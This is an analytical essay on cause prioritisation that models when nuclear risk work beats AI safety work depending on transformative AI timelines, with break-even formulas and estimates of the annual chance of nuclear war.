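# AI safety work or nuclear risk work: how the time left before transformative AI changes the comparison

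## Why preventing nuclear war might count as work for AI safety

Nuclear war and advanced AI could each shape or end humanity's long-term future, and money or time devoted to one is not available for the other. *Nuclear risk work* makes nuclear war less likely (prevention), for example through arms-control talks, or makes its consequences less severe (resilience), for example through plans to feed people after soot from burning cities has blocked the sunlight. *Direct AI safety work* is technical or policy work intended to lower the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. A nuclear war could kill the researchers and wreck the institutions on which AI safety depends, so preventing one also protects the time available for that work.

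The number of years to protect depends on when *transformative AI* arrives. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. An *AI timeline* is the number of years from now until it arrives, assuming no nuclear war happens first. Nobody knows this number, so people usually express a timeline as a probability distribution over dates.

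In an online discussion among effective altruists, one participant asked whether it is more effective to work on safe AI directly or to work on nuclear war so that humanity has more years to develop safe AI. The participant thought the answer would depend heavily on AI timelines, which had not seemed obviously relevant to work on the aftermath of a nuclear war. The person who replied was probably David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. He mentioned his own analysis comparing the cost-effectiveness of alternate foods with AI safety work. *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods"* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023) defends a comparison of this kind. He agreed that timelines matter, because if AI comes soon, nuclear weapons threaten humanity for fewer years before it arrives. This was one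 reason his analysis looked only about 20 years ahead.

Nuclear work of this sort raises the expected number of years available for AI safety work by preventing a war that would cut them short, not by slowing AI down.

### Why survival alone adds so little

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an *existential catastrophe* as an event that either annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. Extinction is the clearest case. A nuclear war would also qualify if the survivors never rebuilt, but not if they recovered fully in two centuries, however many people it killed.

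Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is always 0.1% a year. Humanity can then expect to last about 1,000 years (one divided by the annual chance). Permanently halving the risk raises that to 2,000 years. An extra thousand years of civilisation is a very large benefit, but it is far less than the billions of years that lead some people to put existential risk above every other cause. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum essay, links the 0.1% figure to the economist Nicholas Stern and cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thinks it is at least ten times too high. At 0.01% a year, humanity can expect to last 10,000 years, and halving the risk adds another 10,000, which is still far short of billions.

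Even this overstates what nuclear work could do. Nuclear war is only one source of the danger. If it accounted for a tenth of the 0.1% annual risk, eliminating it permanently would lower the risk to 0.09% and add about 111 years to the expectation. A good programme might lower the chance of nuclear war for some decades, but no programme would eliminate it permanently.

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, calculated the value of a temporary reduction in extinction risk, building on an unpublished analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord. Let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century. The chance of surviving *t* centuries is then (1 − *r*)ᵗ, and summing these chances from *t* = 1 onward gives an expected duration of 1/*r* − 1 centuries. If an intervention removes a fraction *c* of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the expected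 duration becomes 1/*r* − 1 + *c*. Halving this century's risk therefore adds half a century to the expected duration, whatever the value of *r*.

Halving the risk gains the same fifty years in expectation whether the risk is high or low, because a longer future offsets the smaller reduction in risk. If the risk is 50% a century, halving it removes 25 percentage points, but there is little future to gain. If the risk is 1%, halving it removes only half a point, but the future is long (99 centuries on average). Sittler assumes here that people can cut a given fraction of a risk about as easily when it is small as when it is large. Without that assumption, reducing risk would be worth much more in low-risk worlds, but the assumption seems to fit how risk reduction usually goes, since the last percentage point is rarely the easiest to remove.

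Reducing the risk this century adds much more to humanity's expected duration if the risk later falls. In Sittler's example, the risk is 10% a century for a thousand years and then drops permanently to 0.1%. Humanity has roughly a 35% chance of surviving the ten dangerous centuries, and the era after them lasts about a thousand centuries on average, so the expected duration is about 351 centuries. Halving the risk this century raises the chance of surviving it from 90% to 95%. The chance of reaching each later century rises in the same proportion, which adds 19.5 centuries to the expected duration. That is 39 times what the same work would add under constant risk.

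Almost all of the long-term value of preventing a nuclear war therefore depends on reaching some later event that makes the world much safer. Sittler describes two such events. One is *technological maturity*, when humanity has discovered every major technology and survived them all. The other is the settlement of many star systems, too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. In the forum exchange, the main candidate was safe AI, with space settlement as the alternative. Denkenberger argued that lowering the chance of a civilisation-ending war raises the chance of reaching either one, and that this could give nuclear work overwhelming value. His questioner accepted the reasoning but pointed out that nuclear work would then owe that value to the safe AI expected to follow, so it has to compete with efforts to produce safe AI directly.

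### Whether the dangerous period ends

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts this mathematics but doubts that risk will fall. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), he extended the model of Ord and Sittler (whom he cites as Thomas Adamczewski), and he developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*, published in a philosophy journal in 2023. He challenges the common combination of beliefs that existential risk this century is very high, say 20%, and that reducing it has astronomical value. With a constant 20% risk per century, the expected future is worth only four times the present century, and eliminating this century's risk gains at most one century's worth of value.

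Thorstad then looks for assumptions that would let the pessimist still assign astronomical value to reducing risk. He first lets the value of each century grow, as it might if populations and living standards rise. If value grows linearly, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth half of the present century. If it grows with the square of the number of centuries, the cut is worth 4.5 times the present century. He also considers an intervention that lowers the risk in every century by 10%, which is worth five-ninths of the present century. None of these values is astronomical. The *time of perils* hypothesis would make the value astronomical. It holds that risk is high now but will drop to a very low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries. Thorstad traces the idea to the astronomer Carl Sagan and considers it poorly supported.

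The value of reducing risk this century depends a good deal on how long the perilous period lasts. In Sittler's example, if the danger lasted one century instead of ten, halving this century's risk would add about 50 centuries. If it lasted thirty, the gain would be under three centuries, since humanity would probably perish in a later dangerous century anyway. There are reasons to think the danger might persist. Bostrom compares the history of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Sittler points out that if maturity requires 500 technologies and each carries an independent 1% risk, the chance of surviving them all is below 1%.

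One commenter on Thorstad's forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected to the assumption that risk stays constant even in the safe era. Even a risk of one in 10,000 per century would make it practically impossible to last ten billion years, which the commenter found absurd for a civilisation actively trying to survive. Thorstad replied that any real chance of permanent survival usually requires risk to keep falling indefinitely, and fast enough, rather than just be low, and that somebody has to explain why it would.

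A stronger reply requires only a good chance that the safe era will come, not proof. In the discussion of another forum post, *The discount rate is not zero*, a commenter listed ways in which the world could settle into a stable state. Aligned AI (AI that reliably pursues what its makers intend) could block threats from misaligned AI, and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for as long as the systems last. If humanity has a better than even chance of reaching such a state, its life expectancy is more than half what it would be if success were certain, which is a small difference in orders of magnitude. Thorstad has considered a credence of one in 100,000, which would reduce the value of the best long-term projects by five orders of magnitude. The disagreement is therefore largely about what credence is reasonable.

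It is hard to justify a figure as low as one in 100,000 without a specific argument. Commenters on Thorstad's post tried to settle the matter from general patterns, but neither side prevailed. One argued that since risk was low for most of human history, a return to low risk is no stranger than permanent danger. Another replied that a steady upward trend and rare, sudden jumps would both favour lasting danger, and that the exercise was of little use if it ignored technology, especially AI. According to the first commenter, Thorstad complains in the paper of a lack of good arguments for the time of perils that do not depend on AI. Setting AI aside is sensible for most purposes, but in a comparison of nuclear work with AI safety work, it leaves out the main way anyone expects the danger to end.

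The dispute also matters less for choosing between AI safety and nuclear risk work than for choosing between either of them and a cause such as relieving poverty. Assigning a low probability to the safe era reduces the long-term value of preventing a nuclear war and of preventing an AI catastrophe by about the same factor, so the ratio between them barely changes. But if space settlement could make humanity safe without transformative AI, surviving the nuclear danger would have long-term value in some futures where AI safety work had nothing to contribute.

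### Danger that builds up and danger that comes with a change

Timelines should favour one kind of work over the other because of the distinction between state risks and step risks. *State vs. step risk*, a wiki entry for effective altruists, credits this distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), with some earlier appearances elsewhere. A *state risk* comes from being in a dangerous condition, and it accumulates with the time spent there. For example, a large asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving into a new condition. Its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes, so there is no general presumption for or against delay. The entry names AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

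It also associates state risks with nature and step risks with human activity, but nuclear war is a state risk that humans created. Although inventing the bomb was a step, living year after year with armed missiles and governments that might misread a radar screen is a state. The relevant quantity is therefore the *annual nuclear hazard*, the probability per year of a nuclear war large enough to affect the long-term future. How much such a war matters depends on the *loss given war*, the fraction of the long-term future's expected value that it would destroy. The corresponding quantity for AI is the *AI catastrophe risk*, which is not an annual rate but the overall probability that transformative AI, once it arrives, permanently destroys most of the future's value.

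If the annual risk of nuclear war is small and steady, the total risk before transformative AI arrives is about half as large over a ten-year wait as over a twenty-year wait. The risk of an AI catastrophe does not fall with the shorter wait and, if anything, rises, because people have had less time to prepare. Short timelines therefore reduce the harm that nuclear work could prevent without shrinking the problem that AI safety work addresses.

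If transformative AI were twenty years away, a war that ended civilisation in the fifth year would eliminate fifteen years of safety research and the chance to reach a safe future. Preventing the war would preserve those years, but they would make AI safer only if people used them to work on safety. A war that civilisation survived might also do harm. Denkenberger suggested in the exchange that the AI built after such a war could end up with worse values.

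Neither label fits perfectly. Some AI danger builds up with time, since every year that many companies and governments run powerful systems brings more chances for accidents and misuse. Nuclear missiles will also still be in their silos the day after transformative AI arrives. Counting nuclear danger only up to that date assumes that transformative AI will either remove the danger or change it so much that today's work no longer affects it. That assumption seems more likely than not to be right, but it is well short of certain. To the extent it is wrong, short timelines count less against nuclear work.

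### Whose lives count

All of this assumes that we care about people who do not exist yet. *High risk, low reward* starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He thought the second many times worse, because it also prevents every life that would have followed. Sittler's model makes the same assumption, since it adds up the value of all lives whenever they occur. The model supports spending resources on survival only if the future will be good on balance.

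For someone who counts only people now alive, the second war is about 1% worse than the first. Reducing existential risk can still be worth funding on that view. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a forum post, supposes that an extra $100 million a year for 30 years would cut the existential risk from AI from 10% to 9.9%. With eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives in expectation at $375 each, compared with roughly $4,500 for global health programmes, as estimated by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The inputs are guesses. If the money achieved a tenth as much, the cost would be $3,750 a life, much closer to GiveWell's figure.

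If only the lives of people alive today count, the balance between the two fields shifts. A nuclear war then matters according to how many people it kills, even if it doesn't threaten the long-term future, and a war that kills billions is close to extinction by that measure. Resilience work gains the most, because feeding survivors saves present lives whether or not civilisation would have recovered without it. Timelines still determine how many years of nuclear danger come before transformative AI, but they now also affect the case for AI safety work, because if transformative AI is sixty years off, most people alive today will have died of something else before it arrives.

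## Writing down the comparison

In a simple model, the danger of nuclear war comes first and the danger from AI follows. Its inputs are the AI timeline *T* in years, the annual nuclear hazard *h*, the loss given war *L* and the AI catastrophe risk *p*. One unit of effort, say a million dollars or a year of a skilled person's time, removes a fraction *f* of the nuclear risk if spent on nuclear work, or a fraction *g* of the AI risk if spent on AI safety.

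### The chance of war before transformative AI

If the chance of war is *h* each year, the chance of getting through one year without a war is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. The chance *N* of at least one war before transformative AI is whatever remains:

*N* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ

In *Will Aldred's Quick takes*, a collection of short forum posts, Aldred (2022) used this formula to explain why shorter AI timelines make nuclear risk work less important. He assumed an annual risk of 0.5%, which gives a 22% chance of a nuclear conflict before transformative AI arrives if it is 50 years away, and a 7% chance if it is 15 years away. For a five-year timeline, the formula gives 2.5%.

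The chance of war grows almost in proportion to *T*, but a little more slowly over long periods. When *T* is 50, *N* is 22% rather than the 25% given by multiplying 0.5% by 50, because a future with two or more wars counts only once in *N*.

Aldred noted that his calculation treats each year's risk as independent of the others. Real nuclear danger is surely less regular, since a crisis can run from one year into the next. Uncertainty about *h* also links the years, because a long peace is some evidence that the hazard was low all along. This link has little effect. Someone who thinks *h* is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.9% should put the chance of war over 50 years at about 21%.

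He also assumed, as the model here does, that nuclear danger can be ignored once transformative AI arrives. Aldred applied the 0.5% to nuclear conflict in general, but *h* should be the chance of a war large enough to affect the long-term future, so it should be lower if most nuclear conflicts would stay small.

The same calculation could apply to other risks. Aldred writes in his post that short timelines make "everything else less important", and he lists asteroids and engineered pandemics alongside nuclear war.

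### From the chance of war to the value of the work

Let the long-term future be worth 1 if neither catastrophe happens. A war happens with probability *N* and destroys a fraction *L* of that value on average, so the expected fraction left when transformative AI arrives is 1 − *N·L*. AI then destroys the future with probability *p*. (The model treats this loss as total, which slightly overstates it.) The expected value of the future is therefore:

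(1 − *N·L*)(1 − *p*)

Multiplying the two terms assumes that AI would be just as dangerous in a world recovering from nuclear war as in one that had avoided it. There are good reasons to doubt this assumption, but it is a sensible starting point.

Now suppose someone spends one unit of effort on nuclear work. Prevention lowers *N* and resilience lowers *L*, but only their product appears in the formula, so a single fraction *f* covers both. The expected loss from war falls from *N·L* to (1 − *f*)*N·L*. Subtracting the old value of the future from the new one leaves the return on the effort:

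return on nuclear work = *f·N·L*·(1 − *p*)

If the unit goes to AI safety instead, *p* falls to (1 − *g*)*p*, and the same subtraction gives:

return on AI safety work = *g·p*·(1 − *N·L*)

Each return includes the chance that the future survives the other danger, so saving the world from a nuclear war is worth less if AI is likely to destroy it afterwards, and making AI safe is worth less if a war is likely to come first. The effect is small when both risks are small. With *p* at 10%, cutting the AI risk by one percentage point is worth about a tenth more than cutting the expected loss from war by the same amount, and with *p* at 50%, nearly twice as much.

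The two kinds of work are equally good when the returns are equal. Setting one expression equal to the other and solving for *f*/*g* gives the *break-even multiplier*, which is how many times larger *f* must be than *g* for nuclear work to match AI safety work:

*f*/*g* = *p*(1 − *N·L*) / (*N·L*(1 − *p*))

The worked example uses *h* = 0.5%, *L* = 10% and *p* = 10%, which are round numbers for illustration, not estimates. In the table, a "point" is one percentage point of the value of a future without catastrophe.

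| | *T* = 5 | *T* = 15 | *T* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of war before transformative AI (*N*) | 2.5% | 7.2% | 22.2% |
| Gain from ending all nuclear risk before transformative AI | 0.22 points | 0.65 points | 2.0 points |
| Gain from ending all AI risk | 9.98 points | 9.93 points | 9.78 points |
| Break-even multiplier | 45 | 15 | 5 |

If transformative AI is 15 years away, a project that removes 1% of the AI risk is as good as one that removes 15% of the nuclear risk. If it is five years away, the nuclear project would have to remove 45% to be as good.

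Nuclear work can be worth at most the value of eliminating all nuclear risk. If transformative AI is five years away, that is worth as much as cutting the AI risk by 2.2% (from 10% to about 9.8%). The equivalent cut is 6.6% if transformative AI is 15 years away and about 20% if it is 50 years away. On these inputs, an AI safety programme that would remove 5% of the AI risk is worth more than any possible nuclear work on the five-year timeline.

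For quick estimates, *N* is close to *h·T* and the multiplier is close to *p*/(1 − *p*) divided by *h·L·T*. With the illustrative inputs, the multiplier is about 222/*T*, which gives 44, 15 and 4.4 for the three timelines. These estimates are accurate enough given how rough the inputs are.

### When a change of timeline changes the ranking

The multiplier is about nine times as large on a five-year timeline as on a 50-year one. Whether this changes which kind of work is better depends on the true ratio of *f* to *g*. If a unit of nuclear work removes three times as large a share of nuclear risk as a unit of AI safety work removes of AI risk, AI safety is better on all three timelines, narrowly at 50 years and by a wide margin at five. If the ratio is 60, nuclear work is better on all three. The ranking depends on which of these timelines is right only if the ratio is between about 5 and 45.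 At a ratio of 10, for example, AI safety is better if transformative AI arrives within about 23 years, and nuclear work is better if it arrives later.

Outside that range, timelines still change how far ahead the better option is, which matters to people whose abilities suit them to one field. A specialist in arms control might have an *f* many times that of a newcomer and almost no *g*. If AI safety is ahead by a factor of two for a typical worker, the specialist should probably stay in arms control, but if it is ahead by a factor of 40, even a specialist may do better to retrain or donate. The ratio *f*/*g* therefore depends on the particular person or funder as much as on the two fields, and it is the hardest quantity in the model to estimate.

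The multiplier also depends heavily on *L* and *p*, so two people who agree on the timeline can still disagree about what to fund. Lowering *L* from 10% to 1% raises the multiplier about tenfold, to roughly 450, 150 and 50. *L* could be smaller still. *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives figures for the next century which imply that only one nuclear war in several thousand would be an existential catastrophe. The AI risk, *p*, matters just as much. With *L* back at 10% and *p* at 50%, the multiplier is about 400 at five years and 44 at 50. With *p* at 1%, it is 4 at five years and below one half at 50, so nuclear work could be the better choice even if it removed a smaller share of its risk.

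Published risk figures often include an unstated timeline. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless?* (2025), an essay by the Worldview Investigation Team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites Toby Ord's estimates that the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. Using these directly as *N·L* and *p* gives a multiplier of about 110. But the nuclear figure covers a full century. If the risk is spread evenly and transformative AI arrives in 15 years, only 15 of those hundred years count, and the multiplier is about 740. Anyone who expects AI soon but compares the two estimates without this adjustment overestimates the relative value of nuclear work several times over.

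### Does the return on AI safety change too?

In the table, the timeline mainly affects the gain from ending nuclear risk. Compared with a 50-year timeline, that gain is 67% smaller at 15 years and 89% smaller at five. The gain from ending AI risk barely changes (9.78 points at 50 years, 9.98 at five), and it is slightly larger on the shorter timeline only because a nuclear war is less likely to happen first.

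The Rethink Priorities essay argues against a much stronger claim, that the coming of AI makes work on other problems nearly useless. One commenter thought a moderate version deserved more attention, in which AI lowers the expected value of other work by perhaps 50 to 90%. The illustrative model happens to produce reductions of about that size for nuclear work. Another commenter objected that the essay addressed only whether AI *undercuts* other work, when the more important question was whether AI *outweighs* it. The break-even multiplier includes both effects, because nuclear work loses value as *T* shrinks, and its remaining value is then compared with a return on AI safety work that was larger from the start.

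Aldred's post claims that shorter timelines also make AI risk more important. In the model, they do so substantially only if *p* is higher when AI comes sooner, which is plausible. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a rough guess at the size of the effect. It puts the risk at 50% if superintelligent AI had appeared in 2022, and supposes that each further year of alignment research (research on getting AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) lowers the risk by about one percentage point. At that rate, it would take about 50 years to solve the problem, meaning to reduce the risk to something like 1 in 1,000.

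If *p* follows that line from 50% today, it is 45% at five years and 35% at 15, and the multipliers become about 330 and 74. At 50 years, *p* is 1 in 1,000 and the multiplier is about 0.04. Nuclear work would then rank higher even if a unit of effort removed only a twentieth as large a share of nuclear risk as it would of AI risk. With *p* falling this way, the ranking depends on the timeline for almost any believable ratio of *f* to *g*.

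That result is too strong, for two reasons. First, the straight line is a simplification, and the person who made the guess calls it very uncertain. Researchers may solve the easy problems first, which would make early years of research worth more. But researchers working close to the arrival date will know more about which techniques the first superintelligent systems will use, which would make late years worth more. The second and larger problem is that *p* falls over the 50 years only because people spend those years on AI safety. Measuring the value of safety work by the small risk left at the end ignores the work that reduced it. A funder with a 50-year timeline could not skip the research and still expect the risk to fall to 1 in 1,000.

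Letting *p* rise somewhat as timelines shorten seems right, which would make the ninefold change in the multiplier a low estimate of how much timelines matter. The two effects are best kept separate, because the fall in *N* is simple arithmetic once *h* is fixed, while the rise in *p* is based on guesses about how fast research progresses.

### How many years nuclear work can buy

*Near term focus robustness and flow through effects*, the forum exchange on AI and nuclear war, describes the hoped-for benefit of nuclear work as more years to develop safe AI. The model can quantify that benefit.

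Suppose, to give the idea its best chance, that any nuclear war ends AI safety work for good. The first year of work is certain to be available, the second is available with probability 1 − *h*, the third with probability (1 − *h*)², and so on up to year *T*. These probabilities add up to the expected number of war-free years:

(1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ) / *h*

At *h* = 0.5%, the result is 4.95 years out of five, 14.5 out of 15 and 44.3 out of 50. Ending nuclear risk entirely would therefore add about 0.05 years (18 days) on a five-year timeline, half a year on a 15-year timeline and 5.7 years on a 50-year one. A project that removed 1% of the risk would add roughly a hundredth of each amount, or about two days on the 15-year timeline.

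This sum counts a year as available if no war has happened before that year begins. The sums in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* leave out any period in which the catastrophe occurs. Under his convention, ending nuclear risk would add 0.07, 0.6 and 5.9 years, so the choice of convention makes little difference.

When the timeline lengthens from five years to 50, the chance of war rises about ninefold, but the expected loss of years rises more than a hundredfold. A longer timeline gives war more time to happen, so *N* is roughly *h·T*. It also increases the years lost if war happens, because a war at a random moment cuts off about half the period on average, or *T*/2 years. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of roughly *h·T*²/2, which grows with the square of the timeline.

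However, counting years leaves out most of what a war could destroy. If a war ended civilisation one year before transformative AI was due, this measure would count one lost year and omit everything that might have come afterwards. Thorstad's formula for a time of perils shows how much larger that later loss can be. It splits the value of reducing risk into the part that people would enjoy during the dangerous period and the part that comes from a better chance of reaching safety. In one of his examples, the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 16 centuries of human life at today's value, of which less than 0.04 of a century falls within the dangerous period.

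The chance of war, *N*, has the opposite weakness, since it is the same whether a war would come in year 2 or in year 14. The date would hardly matter to the long-term future if the war ended civilisation. But it could matter a good deal if civilisation survived and the war closed the laboratories and scattered the researchers for a decade, because the survivors would face transformative AI with less preparation and *p* would be higher.

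Adding both losses in full would also be a mistake. If a war ends civilisation, nobody is left to build AI, so the lost years of safety research are not a further loss. They count separately only in wars that civilisation survives, and only if AI then arrives before safety research has caught up.

The guess that each year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one percentage point gives a rough upper limit on the value of the lost years. If every war stopped safety research permanently but left AI development on schedule, ending nuclear risk would lower expected AI risk by 0.05 points on a five-year timeline, 0.5 points on a 15-year timeline and 5.7 points on a 50-year timeline. The corresponding gains in the table, from protecting the future against war itself, are 0.22, 0.65 and 2.0 points. Even in this extreme case, the lost years matter less than the direct loss on short timelines, though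 they could matter more on a 50-year timeline. The real reductions in AI risk are probably far smaller, because a war that destroyed AI safety research would likely also set back the chip factories and the AI companies.

The same 2022 report compares its guess of one point gained from a year of research with the risk that builds up each year from nuclear war, climate change, asteroids and other state risks, which it puts at 0.003 points in total. The gain is about 300 times the risk, and the author concludes that delaying superintelligent AI would be wise if state risks were the only other danger. The illustrative inputs here put the risk from nuclear war much higher (*h·L* is 0.05 points a year), but the gain would still be about 20 times the risk. A year of preparation may well be very valuable, but preventing nuclear war is a weak way to get one when the timeline is short, because the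 year was very likely to be available anyway.

### Work that takes time to have an effect

So far, each project in the model has taken effect on the first day, but real nuclear projects take longer. Governments have to negotiate and ratify a treaty, and a food programme has to build up stocks or test its methods before it can feed anyone. If a project needs four years to take effect, it protects one year of a five-year timeline (20%), 11 years of a 15-year timeline (73%) or 46 years of a 50-year timeline (92%).

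Including the delay means replacing *N* in the return on nuclear work with the chance that the first war comes after year 4. That chance is 0.5% on a five-year timeline, 5.3% on a 15-year one and 20% on a 50-year one. The break-even multiplier then rises from 45 to about 226 at five years, from 15 to 21 at 15 years, and from 4.9 to 5.4 at 50 years. The delay therefore makes the project about five times less attractive on a five-year timeline but hardly matters on a 50-year one.

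An AI safety technique that takes four years to develop is ready in time if transformative AI arrives in year 5, but useless if it arrives in year 3. In this model, the technique keeps its full value as long as it is ready before transformative AI arrives, whereas nuclear work loses some value with every year of delay. *State vs. step risk* concludes more generally that there is some reason to reduce state risks as early as possible.

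Rethink Priorities recommends asking whether any project's benefits will arrive in six months, five years or 50 years. For someone who expects transformative AI soon, the answer could matter more than the choice between fields. If transformative AI is five years away, a hotline between two governments that starts working in six months would reduce risk for four and a half of those years, while a treaty that takes four years would reduce it for one. If the two cost the same and would each remove the same fraction of the annual risk once in place, the hotline is worth about four and a half times as much.

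A project's benefits can also end before transformative AI arrives, as when governments abandon a treaty or stored food spoils. Suppose a project takes effect after four years, eliminates nuclear risk for ten years and then stops working. It protects one year on a five-year timeline and ten years on either a 15-year or a 50-year timeline. But it would remove about 66% of the nuclear risk before transformative AI on the 15-year timeline and only 18% on the 50-year one, because most of the risk on the longer timeline would come after the project stopped working.

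For a project like this, *f* shrinks as *T* grows, so holding it fixed gives the wrong answer. The project's total value is slightly lower on the 50-year timeline than on the 15-year one, because even if it prevents a war in year 10, another might break out in year 30. The multiplier therefore falls from 15 to 5, as the timeline lengthens from 15 years to 50, only for nuclear work whose effects last for decades.

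## Estimating the chance and the cost of nuclear war

The worked example used round numbers for the annual nuclear hazard *h* (0.5%) and the loss given war *L* (10%). Anyone replacing them with estimates first has to decide which wars to count. A nuclear war could be one warhead fired at a warship, a regional war between India and Pakistan, or an exchange of thousands of warheads between Russia and the United States. The smallest of these is much more likely than the largest and would do much less harm. Combining the chance of any nuclear explosion with the damage from a full exchange would therefore overstate the danger several times over.

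### False alarms

One way to estimate *h* is to list the steps that could lead to war and estimate the chance of each. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) does this for wars that begin when American or Russian leaders wrongly conclude that the other side has attacked and launch what they believe is a counterattack. It uses a *fault tree*, a diagram that engineers also use for nuclear power plants. The diagram starts from the accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it.

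In the American warning system, officers hold a conference when one type of sensor signals a possible attack. If a second type of sensor confirms the signal, they hold a second, more serious conference, and if they are highly confident that the attack is real, they brief the president. The president might have half an hour to decide whether to launch, or almost no time if the missiles seem to come from a nearby submarine. For a false alarm to start a war in calm times, it has to reach the second conference, the officers have to brief the president, and the president has to order a launch. In a crisis, an unresolved signal from one type of sensor might be enough.

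Some of these steps have a public record. The American system produced between 43 and 255 first-level alarms a year from 1977 to 1983. The estimate uses 2% a year as the most likely chance of a US–Russia crisis, counting the Cuban Missile Crisis as the only one in 50 years. Nobody has ever launched missiles because of a false alarm, so the chance of a launch had to be inferred from the lack of any examples.

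Across 10,000 runs of the model with different inputs, the median chance of inadvertent war was 0.9% a year and the mean was 2%. The middle 90% of results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and the mean to 1%.

The top of that range is hard to reconcile with history. At 7% a year, the chance of going four decades without such a war is about 5%, compared with about 45% at 2% a year. Barrett and colleagues think some of their inputs are probably too high, though they left out many ways a war could start by mistake. They advise readers to give the exact figures less weight than the ranges and overall trends. Their model also excludes deliberate attacks and every other nuclear-armed country, so it covers only part of *h*.

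### The years without a nuclear war

Another method needs nothing but the calendar. Let *q* be the chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year, and suppose that before looking at the record we consider every value of *q* from 0 to 1 equally likely (a *uniform prior*). If the true value is *q*, the probability of *n* quiet years in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Rescaling this expression so that the total probability is 1 gives the updated distribution for *q*:

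(*n* + 1)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The mean of this distribution is 1/(*n* + 2). There were 77 years without nuclear war from 1946 to 2022, so the estimate is 1/79, or about 1.3% a year. Adding 2023, 2024 and 2025 lowers it only to 1.2%.

This estimate is rough. With 77 years without a nuclear war, the middle 90% of the distribution runs from about 0.07% to 3.8% a year. The starting assumption is also pessimistic, since it implies an average chance of 50% a year before considering any evidence. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to very low and very high values, would halve the estimate to about 0.6%.

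The problem is worse when the record is short. Barrett and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the chance that leaders would launch on a false alarm, counting past alarms instead of years. If leaders had faced one such alarm and held back, the formula would still give a one-in-three chance of a launch the next time. This is probably part of why their results are so high.

Because *h* is so uncertain, the estimate also depends on whether we use the whole distribution or only its mean, especially over longer periods. Using the whole distribution, the chance of at least one nuclear attack in the next *T* years is *T*/(*n* + 1 + *T*), which is 16% over 15 years and 39% over 50. Treating *h* as a known constant of 1.3% gives 17% and 47%.

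We can use the historical record to estimate the chance of nuclear use of any size, but not how often a first explosion would lead to a thousand more. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be left to study it if a war had killed everyone. This bias hardly matters for the great majority of possible wars, which would leave survivors.

### Forecasts

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) how likely it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the specialists, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the American public. Over about 20 years, that is roughly 0.25%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year.

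Those figures are averages over calm and dangerous years. The median participant thought that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk. The median specialist put the chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030 at 25%, and thought that an invasion would roughly double the risk.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with a partner organisation, had also held a tournament in 2022 in which 169 forecasters answered questions on existential and catastrophic risks. The institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* describes the nuclear questions. One was whether nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least 10%, which today would mean about 800 million deaths. Williams and colleagues converted the answers to annual rates, which were about 0.11% for the 12 specialists and 0.05 to 0.06% for the 88 superforecasters.

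The superforecasters in the two studies therefore gave almost the same annual probability for 10 million deaths as for 800 million, though the second event is a special case of the first and should be less likely. The studies surveyed different groups in different years, but the match suggests that forecasters do not distinguish very finely between sizes of war.

In early 2024, users of the forecasting website Metaculus gave a 29% chance that somebody would detonate a nuclear weapon as an act of war before 2050, or about 1.3% a year. On separate questions, they gave a 39% chance of more than 100 detonations and an 11% chance of more than 1,000 if there was at least one deadly detonation. Multiplying these by the yearly chance gives about 0.5% a year for a war with more than 100 detonations and 0.14% for one with more than 1,000.

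| Event | Basis | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear weapon used in war | 77 quiet years, uniform prior | 1.3% |
| Any nuclear weapon used in war | Metaculus users | 1.3% |
| US or Russian launch on a false alarm | Barrett and colleagues | 0.9% (median), 2% (mean) |
| More than 100 detonations | Metaculus users | 0.5% |
| More than 1,000 detonations | Metaculus users | 0.14% |
| At least 10 million deaths | Williams and colleagues | 0.25% (specialists), 0.05% (superforecasters) |
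| At least 10% of humanity killed | 2022 tournament | 0.11% (specialists), 0.05–0.06% (superforecasters) |

Older surveys show how much the wording matters. In a 2005 survey of 79 security experts for Senator Richard Lugar, the median forecast was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2% a year. But 79% of the respondents thought that terrorists would be the attackers, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk of war between states. In *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters considered a much larger event, a full-scale nuclear war, and put the chance of one beginning in 2022 at 0.35%, which they thought was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War.

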